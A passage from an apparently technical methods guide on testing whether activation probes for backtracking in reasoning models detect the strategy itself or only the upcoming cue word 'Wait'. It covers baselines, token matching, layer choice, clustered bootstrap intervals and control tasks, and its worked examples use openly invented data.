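The angle brackets stand for a dot product. A positive $\alpha$ enlarges the component $\mathbf{h}$ already has along $\mathbf{v}$, so an activation that points away from $\mathbf{v}$ moves further away. A small negative $\alpha$ shrinks the component.

With a positive $\alpha$, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers became about twice as long. With a negative $\alpha$, the 7B distillation of R1 wrote about a third less, and its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.2%. These results measure accuracy and length, not how often the models reflected.

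Making the model continue by appending "wait" to short answers raised Qwen2.5-7B to only 46.0%. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the vector does more than promote a word. But timing could also explain the result, because the formula has the largest effect where the activation already has a large component along $\mathbf{v}$. It could therefore promote "wait" at useful moments, whereas the appended word always comes at the end.

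Their other arguments are weaker. Vectors from maths and science questions were very similar, and the science vector also worked on maths, but a vector that only predicted "wait" should transfer just as well, because the word is the same in both subjects. The vectors also had little similarity to the embedding of "wait". This is evidence against the current-word account, which the choice of position had already addressed. It is much weaker evidence against the coming-word account, since a vector that predicts "wait" needn't point in the same direction as the word's embedding.

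Activations just before "wait" contain some features that seem to promote the word and little else. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) studied the Llama-8B distillation of R1 with a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but learns one shared dictionary for two models, here the distillation and its base model. The researchers scored all 32,768 features by their estimated contribution to the probability of "wait" as the next token. When they amplified the features that promoted it most, many of the continuations quickly collapsed into "WaitWait...". Their best guess is that these features "literally contribute to the wait tokens". A difference of means taken at this position would include such features.

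Some features that suppressed "wait" also had effects beyond word choice, such as making the model start again from its initial approach. Activations at this token therefore contain more than word-prediction information, but contrasting "wait" with no "wait" doesn't isolate the rest.

### Averages and earlier tokens

Averaging activations over the sentence, as Venhoff and colleagues did, leaves both the current-word and coming-word accounts possible. The average also includes the rest of the phrasing, such as "another approach". Researchers who still want the average would benefit from storing each token's activations separately and scoring each token on its own. If the score drops sharply when "Wait" and the token before it are excluded, that would suggest the probe relied mostly on those two tokens.

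Reading activations well before the cue word looks safer. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* takes its activations from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A probe trained there could still be detecting the upcoming cue word if activations carry information about words that far ahead.

Activations carry some information about later tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) predicted later tokens from a single activation with over 48% accuracy at some layers of GPT-J-6B, an older model with no reasoning training.

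Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how well probes predict tokens at increasing distances in three large models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had the models continue 1,200 passages of general text, then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token $k$ places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Common tokens are easy to guess without look-ahead, so they compared the probes with a unigram baseline, which uses only how often each token occurs. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no better than the baseline at any layer.

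Results for reasoning traces look similar. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 reasoning and knowledge tasks and used probes to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead in its traces. Top-five accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined, except on tasks with rigidly structured traces, such as determining whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times.

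A word that earlier text constrains can be decodable long before the model writes it, so eight tokens is not a safe distance. In their second experiment, Ma and Rui gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and trained probes to predict the rhyme word that would end the second line. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes predicted words at the same distance.

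"Wait" may often be easy to predict before it appears. If a sentence is about to give a total of 14 when the problem requires 15, the model may already be likely to write "Wait" after it. Even in general text, an average over all tokens could hide one word that is unusually easy to predict. Predicting whether one particular word will appear is also easier than picking the right word from a vocabulary of over 100,000.

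One could also train a probe at each distance to predict an upcoming cue word, but on ordinary traces its labels would nearly match those of the backtracking probe. A good score for either probe wouldn't show whether it had learned to predict the cue word or the backtracking. The comparison again requires the rare cases where the model writes "Wait" but doesn't backtrack, or backtracks without writing it.

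A low score far ahead of the cue word is ambiguous too. Whatever leads the model to backtrack may not have happened yet, in which case the probe has nothing to detect.

Ma and Rui also tested whether the models used the rhyme information at the line break by replacing the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this shifted up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme (95% interval 48–78%). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had detected the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Both continued to rely on the activation at the original rhyme word. An early signal for "Wait" could likewise be present at a token without influencing what the model does next.

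### Where the current and next tokens match

The cleanest reading position in this literature comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After training, the model's traces settled into a fixed format. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one attempt reads "40 - 14 + 20 = 26 + 20 = 46 (not 28)", and the successful one reads "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)".

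The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on the last token of an attempt's result, just before the opening bracket, to predict whether the word after the bracket would be "this" or "not". They used 327,680 examples for training and 512 for validation. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers.

The next token is a bracket in both classes, so predicting it can't reveal the label. The current token ends a number in both classes. The digit can differ, but the targets vary between problems, so the digit alone should be a poor clue to the label. The fixed format also removes nearly all differences in style.

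It leaves open the possibility that the probe is detecting the word after the bracket, which is only two tokens away and is the label itself. CountDown traces are also rigidly structured, and Xu and colleagues found the most foresight in them. A probe that only detected an upcoming "this" or "not" would therefore do very well here.

Position isn't controlled either, because a successful attempt ends the search and so always comes last. Balancing the two classes by position would help. Cheng and colleagues checked their own direction for this problem and report that it doesn't just detect position. How good 90% is also depends on the mix of classes. In the published example, four of the five attempts fail, so always answering "not" would be right 80% of the time.

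The model also checks every attempt, successful or not, so both of the probe's classes contain checking. The probe therefore separates checks that pass from checks that fail. We can't use it to detect whether a model is verifying something, which is what most people would want from a verification probe.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that do the checking. The feed-forward part of each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream. At each layer, they picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's "success" direction and the 50 most similar to its "failure" direction. Under the logit lens, some of the success vectors promoted words like "yes" and "correctly", and some of the failure vectors promoted Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". The most interpretable vectors were in the second half of the model. The fixed format contains neither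 "yes" nor "correctly", so the success vectors that promote those words promote more than the exact word "this". When the researchers switched off the success vectors, "this" became less likely but remained the model's top choice after a correct attempt.

Attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, mattered more. A model playing CountDown can check a result by comparing it with the target in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues looked for heads that gave the target at least 10% of their attention when the result was correct. They found 33 out of 576, ranked them by how strongly each head's weights would activate the success vectors, and then switched off heads one at a time. On 300 problems that the model had originally solved, switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make it almost always fail to confirm the correct answer and keep searching.

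This is better evidence of checking than the probe's accuracy, because the heads attend to the number needed for a check. However, an activation below layer 17 can't depend on what the layer-17 heads compute, yet the probe was already accurate after the first few layers. Earlier heads may make a rougher comparison, or the early probes may rely on something like position. Other ways of ranking the heads led to different sets that also disabled checking, and the researchers say they found a critical component, not a whole circuit.

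Steering gave a few suggestive examples, but no systematic count. Lee and colleagues added the probe's success direction while the model was working towards a target of 46. After the model reached 52, it wrote "Yes, we got it!" instead of its usual "(this works)". A direction that only promoted the word "this" wouldn't obviously produce that phrase.

The same experiment on a general reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1, shows that the label word can differ from the model's eventual conclusion. The researchers showed the model five solved games so that it would copy the format, and switched off 351 heads. The model usually marked the correct answer as "not" the target at first and then corrected itself, in one case with "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." A label based on the word after the bracket would record a failed check here, although the model got it right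 a moment later.

Matching positions is harder in ordinary traces, because the examples need to match on the probability of cue words as well as on the word that the model wrote. The model samples each word from its next-token probabilities, so a silent backtrack and an ordinary step can both follow a full stop and open with "So" even though those probabilities differed. The model may have given "Wait" a 40% chance before one "So" and a 1% chance before the other, and the activations contain that difference. CountDown mostly avoids this problem because its format makes a bracket almost certain to come next.

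### Which layer to read

It is tempting to keep the layer where the probe is most accurate. For a probe read just before "Wait", this rule favours the layers that say most about the next word. At the last layer $L$, the model's score for "Wait" is

$$\text{score}(\text{Wait}) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}} \cdot \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h}_L)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is a rescaling step and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}}$ is the row of the output matrix for that word. A linear probe can come close to this score by learning weights that resemble $\mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}}$. It would then be a "Wait" detector, whatever its label says.

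The layers just before the last one are also specialised. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a final stage in which the model sharpens its prediction, partly by suppressing unsuitable tokens.

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at every layer to the token just before "Wait", using 535 cases from a 7B distillation of R1 and 1,553 from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. "Wait" entered the top 20 candidates at layer 21 of 28 in the first model and layer 26 of 36 in the second. About three layers earlier, words like "but" and "however" had risen to the top, together with "so" and "therefore". A probe that reads a layer before "Wait" enters the top 20 could therefore still detect "but", which is also a cue word.

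The logit lens also does not show where the information first arrives, because it applies the output matrix directly and so misses predictions that the model stores in another form. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate correction for each layer of eight models to recover such predictions. With these corrections, the model's final top token already ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at 35% a fifth of the way through. The logit lens found almost none of these predictions until roughly the last fifth of the layers, where the model rewrites its prediction in a form that the output matrix can use.

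Reading activations at a middle layer therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. A trained probe may find "Wait" earlier than Du and colleagues' layers 21 and 26, so those layers are best treated as the latest points at which the word becomes available to a probe.

There are still good reasons to prefer the middle layers. Xu and colleagues' probes for the final answer did best somewhere between the middle and the last layer. Zhu and colleagues found that the reflective and non-reflective clusters were clearest at the end of the network, but steering the 1.5B distillation worked best at layer 14 of 28 and often hurt accuracy in late layers. They suspect that changing activations in late layers interferes directly with the choice of token. If so, the layer with the cleanest separation doesn't reliably show where the model settles on a strategy.

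A safer procedure is to train a probe at every layer and report all the scores, both on ordinary traces and on cases where the cue word and the behaviour disagree. The layer should then be chosen using some of the disagreement cases, with the rest held back for the final test. If accuracy keeps rising towards the last layer on ordinary traces but falls on the disagreement cases, the probes at later layers are probably relying on the word the model is about to produce.

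## Comparing the probe with text-only and token-matched baselines

A probe's score means little until the researcher has scored two simpler detectors, a surface baseline and a next-token baseline, on the same cases. In the invented data, a backtracking probe has an AUC of 0.90, but a detector for the word "Wait" gets 0.91. The surface baseline is a classifier that gets only the text, its position in the trace and its length. The next-token baseline uses only the probability that the model gives to cue words as its next token.

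### Building a surface baseline

The usual text-only baseline starts with word counts weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a passage and the fewer passages contain it, so "Wait" counts for more than "the". Counting short phrases too helps separate "but actually" from "but let me". The researcher then adds position and length as features and trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on the same labels and training examples.

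Position can mean the number of tokens so far or the fraction of the finished trace. A live monitor couldn't use the fraction, because the trace's final length isn't known until it ends. The baseline should still include the fraction, since activations carry some information about how far through the trace the model is.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on reasoning traces with an unusually full set of surface baselines. The probe predicts whether a step is important, meaning that the model needs it to reach the correct answer, or removable. It does not predict whether the step is backtracking or verification. The probe used activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens, and was 80–84% accurate on balanced data from five models and two maths datasets.

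The surface features included relative position, length, counts of numbers and operators, similarity to earlier steps, and five word lists, such as a "verification" list containing "wait", "double-check" and "hold on". Each feature correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions, and a linear regression on all of them beat chance but fell well short of the probe. A TF-IDF classifier that counted phrases of up to five words and used the same small neural network as the probe also beat chance but fell well short. When the model processed each step without the preceding trace, accuracy was 8 to 25 percentage points lower. The wording of a step is therefore not enough to predict its importance as well as the probe does.

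The probe may still use cue words for some of its predictions. In the randomly chosen examples that Nikankin and colleagues publish, two steps begin with "Wait", and the probe classified both as removable. It was right about "Wait sign: -4xy?" and wrong about a step confirming that 8² + 15² = 17². Two cases are too few to show whether the probe relies on the word, but sorting its errors by cue word is easy and worth doing on a full test set.

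Any probe looks better against a weak baseline, so Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences. The paper is about detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, so only its method is relevant here. Its baseline combines averaged word embeddings, counts of character fragments, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and likelihoods from a second language model that hasn't seen the questions. For backtracking, a second model could read the same trace and estimate the probability that "Wait" comes next, which would show how predictable the cue is from the text.

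The strongest text-only baseline still needs a limit, because the model computes its activations from the text, and a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, a task unrelated to backtracking. The probes learned from synthetic conversations and had a mean AUC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets. TF-IDF with a support vector machine, the best of several word-count classifiers, did far worse, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that read only the text tended to do better than the probes. Beating a surface baseline therefore only means beating the simple features in it, and the researcher should publish the list of features so that others can add to it.

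Beating a text-only baseline also doesn't mean that the probe ignores individual words. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-count classifier to filter out training examples whose labels were obvious from single words. Their probe still flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they removed "emergency". A backtracking probe could likewise beat word counts by a wide margin and still fire at every "Wait".

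The baseline also needs all the text that the activation could depend on. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the model had reasoned, a probe for its decision had an AUC of 0.664, against 0.631 for TF-IDF on the conversation. The spreads were 0.034 and 0.053, so the difference is little evidence that the probe detected anything beyond the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but the baseline still had only the conversation. The activation could also depend on the reasoning trace, where the model may have stated its decision. For a backtracking probe that averages activations over a sentence, the baseline must include that sentence.

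### Building a next-token baseline

The next-token baseline takes a list $C$ of cue words and adds up their probabilities at the token where the probe reads:

$$p_{\text{cue}} = \sum_{w \in C} P(w \mid \text{text so far}), \qquad s = \log\frac{p_{\text{cue}}}{1 - p_{\text{cue}}}$$

The second expression spreads out small values, so 0.1% and 1% don't look nearly identical. The model already computes these probabilities, so the baseline requires almost no extra compute.

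A tokenizer usually has separate tokens for "Wait" and "wait", with and without a leading space, and the sum for $p_{\text{cue}}$ should include all of them. It should also include other cue words, such as "But" and "Hmm". If the model puts a line break between sentences, the token after the full stop is the line break, so $p_{\text{cue}}$ at the full stop can be close to zero even when "Wait" is almost certain to start the next sentence. In that case, the researcher should compute $p_{\text{cue}}$ at the line break.

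A text baseline can't replace a baseline that uses the model's own next-token probabilities. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give its decision immediately, as one of two symbols. A probe on the last token of the prompt then predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. But the probe's label was the token the model was about to write, so the next-token probabilities would presumably have predicted it just as well.

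The baseline could also use the word the model actually wrote next, as in the invented example. This gives it a slightly unfair advantage over a probe read before the cue word. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a 40% chance and backtracks only if it samples that word. No activation at the full stop can reveal whether "Wait" will be sampled, but the baseline uses the sampled word itself. A probe can do worse for this reason alone, so it makes sense to report both versions.

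Extending the baseline to include the score of every possible next token would effectively turn it into a last-layer probe. A vocabulary has over 100,000 entries and an activation only a few thousand numbers, so the full list of scores generally determines the last-layer activation, up to rescaling.

The correctness probes of Zhang and colleagues detect doubt rather than the act of checking. A next-token baseline would be worth trying on them because they read the last layer at the end of a chunk, often just before a keyword such as "wait". If the model writes "wait" more often after wrong answers, as the error-injection results of Kou and colleagues suggest, some of the AUC could come from information about the next word. The main results compare the probes across datasets and with a non-reasoning model, but include no text-only classifier. For Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC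 of 0.83 on the easier problems of GSM8K, slightly above the 0.82 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. As with the vectors of Zhu and colleagues, such transfer doesn't rule out that the probe relies on the next word.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, compared a different correctness probe with output-based baselines. David had Qwen3-8B work on 1,500 maths problems and tried to predict from the first few tokens of each trace whether the final answer would be right. The probe's AUC was 0.84 after four tokens. A baseline using next-token entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and prefix length never got above 0.59. It trailed the probe by more than 0.21 at eight tokens and by 0.39 near 32.

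Entropy and length were weak baselines. Entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty between "Wait" and "So" from uncertainty between "the" and "a". If length means the number of tokens read so far, it is the same for every trace at a given cutoff. The gap between the probe and these baselines shows that the probe detects more than general uncertainty about the next token, but a cue-word baseline or a text classifier on the question would have been a harder test.

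### Adding activations to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can show an excess that isn't real, as Braun demonstrates in simulation. The simulated activations contained nothing beyond the surface difference, so a valid test should have found an excess about 5% of the time. The test found one 3% of the time with 96 baseline features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the baseline harder to fit, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. A TF-IDF baseline with 100,000 phrases can look weak for the same reason, so it's worth trying small feature sets too and keeping whichever does best within the training data.

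Braun's own remedy is to test how the probe's accuracy changes across layers, after correcting for the change that surface differences alone would cause. That correction was noisy on real models, and allowing for the noise raised the p-value of the paper's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The remedy would also be little help for backtracking, because a probe that detected only the word "Wait" would also get more accurate towards the last layers.

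A better question is how much the activations add once the baseline is already in the model. The researcher reduces the baseline and the probe to one score each, computed on examples that neither saw in training, and fits a logistic regression on both:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a + b\,s_{\text{base}} + c\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

A second regression leaves out the probe. The researcher then compares the two on held-out cases by their log loss:

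$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log_2 p_i + (1-y_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of backtracking, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model backtracks and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes and is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Using one score per detector also keeps thousands of activation values from outweighing a few baseline features.

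On the invented data, predicting 20% for every case gives a log loss of 0.72 bits. A detector that uses only the next word can predict 75% after "Wait" and 2.6% otherwise, which reduces the loss to 0.33 bits. The word therefore provides 0.39 bits of information about backtracking, a little over half of the total. A probe can add at most the remaining 0.33 bits.

The drop in log loss is an estimate of the information that the activation $A$ carries about the label $Y$ once the token $T$ is known:

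$$I(Y; A \mid T) = H(Y \mid T) - H(Y \mid T, A)$$

$H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that an ideal predictor would still have. An imperfect probe makes the estimate too low, which is the safer error because it understates what the activations add. A poorly fitted baseline makes the estimate too high, because correcting the baseline's mistakes then counts as information from the activations. For a yes-or-no token, counting the cases is enough to fit the baseline. The rate of backtracking may rise steeply with $p_{\text{cue}}$ over one range and hardly at all over another, so a baseline that uses $p_{\text{cue}}$ should fit a flexible curve rather than a straight line.

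### Matching on the next token

Token matching removes the cue as a difference between cases by comparing only those that share the next word. The invented data splits into 240 cases where "Wait" comes next (180 with backtracking, 60 without) and 760 where it doesn't (20 with, 740 without). A pure cue detector gives every case in a group the same score, so its AUC falls from 0.91 on the full data to 0.50 within each group.

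The table adds the mixed probe from earlier, which fires at every "Wait" and also catches 10 of the 20 silent backtracks.

| Detector | AUC on all 1,000 | AUC among 240 "Wait" cases | AUC among 760 others | Log loss given the next word (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue word only | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cue word and half of silent backtracks | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Backtracking itself, perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

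On the full data, the mixed probe's AUC is 0.94, only slightly higher than the cue detector's 0.91. Only 16% of the pairs of a positive and a negative case share the next word, so the overall AUC depends mostly on pairs that the word alone can separate. On the 760 pairs that share the next word, the probe's AUC is 0.75 and the cue detector's is 0.50.

The group of 760 is only loosely matched, because it contains every next word except "Wait". Cases where the next word is "But" or "Hmm" should go in their own groups. Cases with the same next word can still differ in how likely "Wait" was, so comparing cases within a narrow band of $p_{\text{cue}}$ is stricter.

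The bands need to be narrow because $p_{\text{cue}}$ can still separate backtracks from ordinary steps within a wide one. For example, if half the cases in a band have a $p_{\text{cue}}$ of 10% and the other half 50%, and backtracking follows exactly as often as $p_{\text{cue}}$ predicts, then $p_{\text{cue}}$ alone has an AUC of 0.74 within that band. A simple check is to compute this AUC for every band and narrow the bands until it is close to 0.5. An alternative is to pair each backtrack with the ordinary step whose $p_{\text{cue}}$ is closest.

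The same approach works for other confounds, and David's results show how much it can change a score. The model solved 85.1% of the easy half of the problems and 32.1% of the hard half, so a detector given only the label "easy" or "hard" would have an AUC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.84 on all problems, but 0.77 among the easy ones and 0.72 among the hard ones. The probe does detect something besides difficulty, though the pooled AUC makes this signal look stronger than it is.

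Researchers should also match cases by source. In Mendi and Bent's data, the cases that called for speaking up came from rebuilt scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could separate the two by source. When Mendi and Bent compared only cases from the same kind of source, the probe's AUC before reasoning dropped to nearly the text baseline. A backtracking test set has the same problem if its silent backtracks come from runs where cue words were banned and its ordinary steps come from normal runs. Researchers can fix this by taking silent backtracks and ordinary steps from both kinds of run.

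### When matching removes the signal

Matching cases on $p_{\text{cue}}$ can hide a probe's ability to detect a strategy, because the strategy may cause the cue word. Suppose that an internal state $S$ makes the model abandon its approach and also raises the probability of "Wait". Cases with the same $p_{\text{cue}}$ will then tend to have similar values of $S$. If nothing else affects the cue, $S$ will be identical in those cases, so even a perfect detector of $S$ would have a matched AUC of 0.50, the same as a detector of the word.

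A probe could detect a real part of the backtracking strategy and still fail to separate the 240 "Wait" cases. In the 60 without backtracking, the model may have reconsidered its approach and then kept it. A probe for reconsidering would then score all 240 cases highly, so it couldn't distinguish these 60 from the 180 with backtracking. A null result after matching therefore shows that the probe adds nothing detectable once the cue word is fixed, but it doesn't prove that the probe detects only the word.

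A positive result is better evidence, but matching can also create a signal. Suppose the strategy is present in 20% of cases and a hesitant style in 10%, independently, and the model writes "Wait" whenever either is present. Among the "Wait" cases, all those without the strategy have the hesitant style, compared with 10% of those with the strategy. A probe trained on these cases alone could reach an AUC of 0.95 by detecting the absence of hesitation. On the full data, where style and strategy are unrelated, it would score 0.50. It is safer to train the probe on ordinary data and use the matched groups only for testing.

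Over-control affects silent backtracks least. If the model gave cue words little probability and backtracked anyway, the strategy was present without its usual effect on the next word, and a strategy probe should still detect it. A matched AUC well above 0.5 in the lowest band of $p_{\text{cue}}$ is therefore the most useful result from this kind of test. If a model backtracks only when cue probability is high, matching cannot separate the two accounts, and the researcher would have to intervene on the model instead.

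### Splitting the data, choosing layers and computing intervals

All of these comparisons can be misleading if sentences from the same problem appear in both the training and test data. Such sentences share numbers, vocabulary and often the same mistake. A probe can then do well by associating these features with how often the model backtracks on that problem.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an 80/20 split over labelled steps rather than over problems, which can put steps from the same problem in both the training and test sets. Information that identifies the problem could then improve a probe's predictions, because the share of removable steps varies a lot between problems. For GPT-OSS-20B on one dataset, it averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Activations that include the preceding trace make the problem easy to identify, while a single step in isolation often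 doesn't, so some of the 8-to-25-point advantage of context may come from this. Keeping all traces of a problem on the same side of the split, together with traces of any problems that differ only in their numbers, would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on separate problems, for instance training on AIME problems up to 2024 and testing on those from 2025. However, they chose the probe's settings on a random fifth of the training chunks, which could include neighbours of chunks the probe had learned from. This doesn't leak test data, but it could favour settings that suit memorising rather than generalising.

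The choice of layer needs the same care. If 36 layers are equally good and their measured AUCs have independent errors with a standard error of 0.03, the highest AUC will be about 0.06 too high on average. Real layers resemble each other, so the bias is smaller, but it is about the size of the gains these tests are meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on their training data, and Mendi and Bent also kept layer selection inside the training split. Nikankin and colleagues avoided the choice by using all layers for their main probe, but they introduced a similar bias by reporting the best evaluation accuracy over 30 passes through the training data.

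The researcher divides the training problems into folds, uses the folds to pick the layer, the regularisation and the baseline's features, and then scores the test problems only once, after making these choices. The baseline should get as much tuning as the probe.

The uncertainty of the result depends on the number of problems as well as the number of sentences. The best AUC that Zhang and colleagues report, for the 32-billion-parameter distillation on AIME, comes from 104 chunks in 25 problems. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent cases is

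$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the average number of cases per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases from the same problem. With about four chunks per problem and a correlation of 0.5 (a guess, but answers to one problem tend to be right or wrong together), the 104 chunks are worth about 40. An interval that treats them as independent would be much too narrow.

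The researcher can compute a confidence interval with a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole problems at random with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results. To measure the gain from activations, each draw should score the baseline and the combined model on the same problems, because both tend to do worse on the same ones. Comparing two separate intervals ignores this overlap and can hide a real gain.

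If the fitted probe stays the same throughout, this interval leaves out the error that comes from fitting it. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap with a fixed probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, while a test that refitted the probe stayed at 2–2.5%. Retraining on several splits of the problems shows how much the gain depends on the fit. If the researcher retrains inside the bootstrap, all copies of a problem must stay on the same side of the split, or the probe will again be tested on problems it was trained on.

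The intervals for silent backtracks will be wide in any case. The mixed probe caught 10 of 20, so its AUC for separating them from the 760 others could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.86, even if all 20 come from different problems. If they come from only eight problems, the range is probably wider. Labelling traces from new problems will narrow it faster than labelling more sentences from the same eight.

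## Using control tasks and selectivity

A probe has many more adjustable weights than a simple baseline, and it can use them to memorise its training data. If activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 training sentences, even a random one. Testing on held-out sentences shows whether the probe has only memorised whole sentences, but it doesn't rule out memorised links between words and labels. For example, if sentences ending in "row" happened to precede backtracking in the training traces, the probe could memorise that link, which would also affect its test score if "row" appeared in the test traces.

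### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They probed ELMo, an older language model.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test data counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe can only learn them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in their real proportions, so common tags stayed common. They then defined

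$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the two largest learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity by 12 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off units during training, slightly lowered the selectivity of both large probes.

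Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe there relied on it more.

Comparing a probe with a control sometimes undermines a result that would otherwise look convincing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes with 1,024 hidden units could decode the colour of an object in six models. The right colour was in the probes' top ten answers at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and the control probes did as well or better in every model (88% against 82% in one of them).

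### A selective probe can still be lexical

The detector from the invented data, whose only input is whether "Wait" comes next, predicts backtracking with 92% accuracy. If it scored 55% on a control task with evenly split random labels, its selectivity would be 37 points. That is higher than the selectivity of any probe in the table above, even though the detector is entirely lexical.

The detector needs only one pair of word and label to do well on the real task, but it does badly on the control task because it can't memorise hundreds of arbitrary pairs. A cue word therefore raises the real score and leaves the control score almost unchanged, so selectivity is high. High selectivity shows that the probe isn't succeeding by memorising arbitrary labels, but not that it reads the strategy rather than a cue word.

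Much of the 37 points also comes from the difference in label proportions between the two tasks. A detector that always answers "no backtracking" is 80% accurate on the real task and 50% on the control, so its selectivity is 30 points even though it ignores the activations. Drawing the control labels in the same proportions as the real ones, as Hewitt and Liang did, avoids this. Using AUC instead of accuracy is simpler, because a constant answer gets 0.5 on both tasks. The "Wait" detector has an AUC of 0.91 on the real task. Selectivities below are differences in AUC unless stated otherwise.

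It is easy to read too much into high selectivity, because a highly selective probe can still be detecting something correlated with the target property instead of the property itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But they also warn that a probe can succeed by detecting a correlated feature, such as word frequency in part-of-speech tagging.

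### Controls that shuffle the labels

Some researchers use a weaker control, shuffling the labels across all examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification got 69–91% with the real labels and an average of 33.2% with shuffled ones. The paper presents the difference as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But a full shuffle removes every link between activations and labels, so any probe should fall to chance on held-out data, and even the "Wait" detector would easily pass this test.

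Shuffling the labels is still an easy way to check for mistakes in the pipeline. For instance, if choosing the layer on the test data has inflated the score, the same procedure on shuffled labels will tend to give an AUC above 0.5. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffling only to check the association between labels and activations, and adds a surface-text control and a random compression of each activation to 64 numbers.

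Shuffling labels is more informative when the shuffle keeps some of the data's structure. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question one fixed random label. In a backtracking dataset, giving every sentence from a problem the same random label would test the data split, because the control probe should score at chance unless some problems appear in both the training and test sets.

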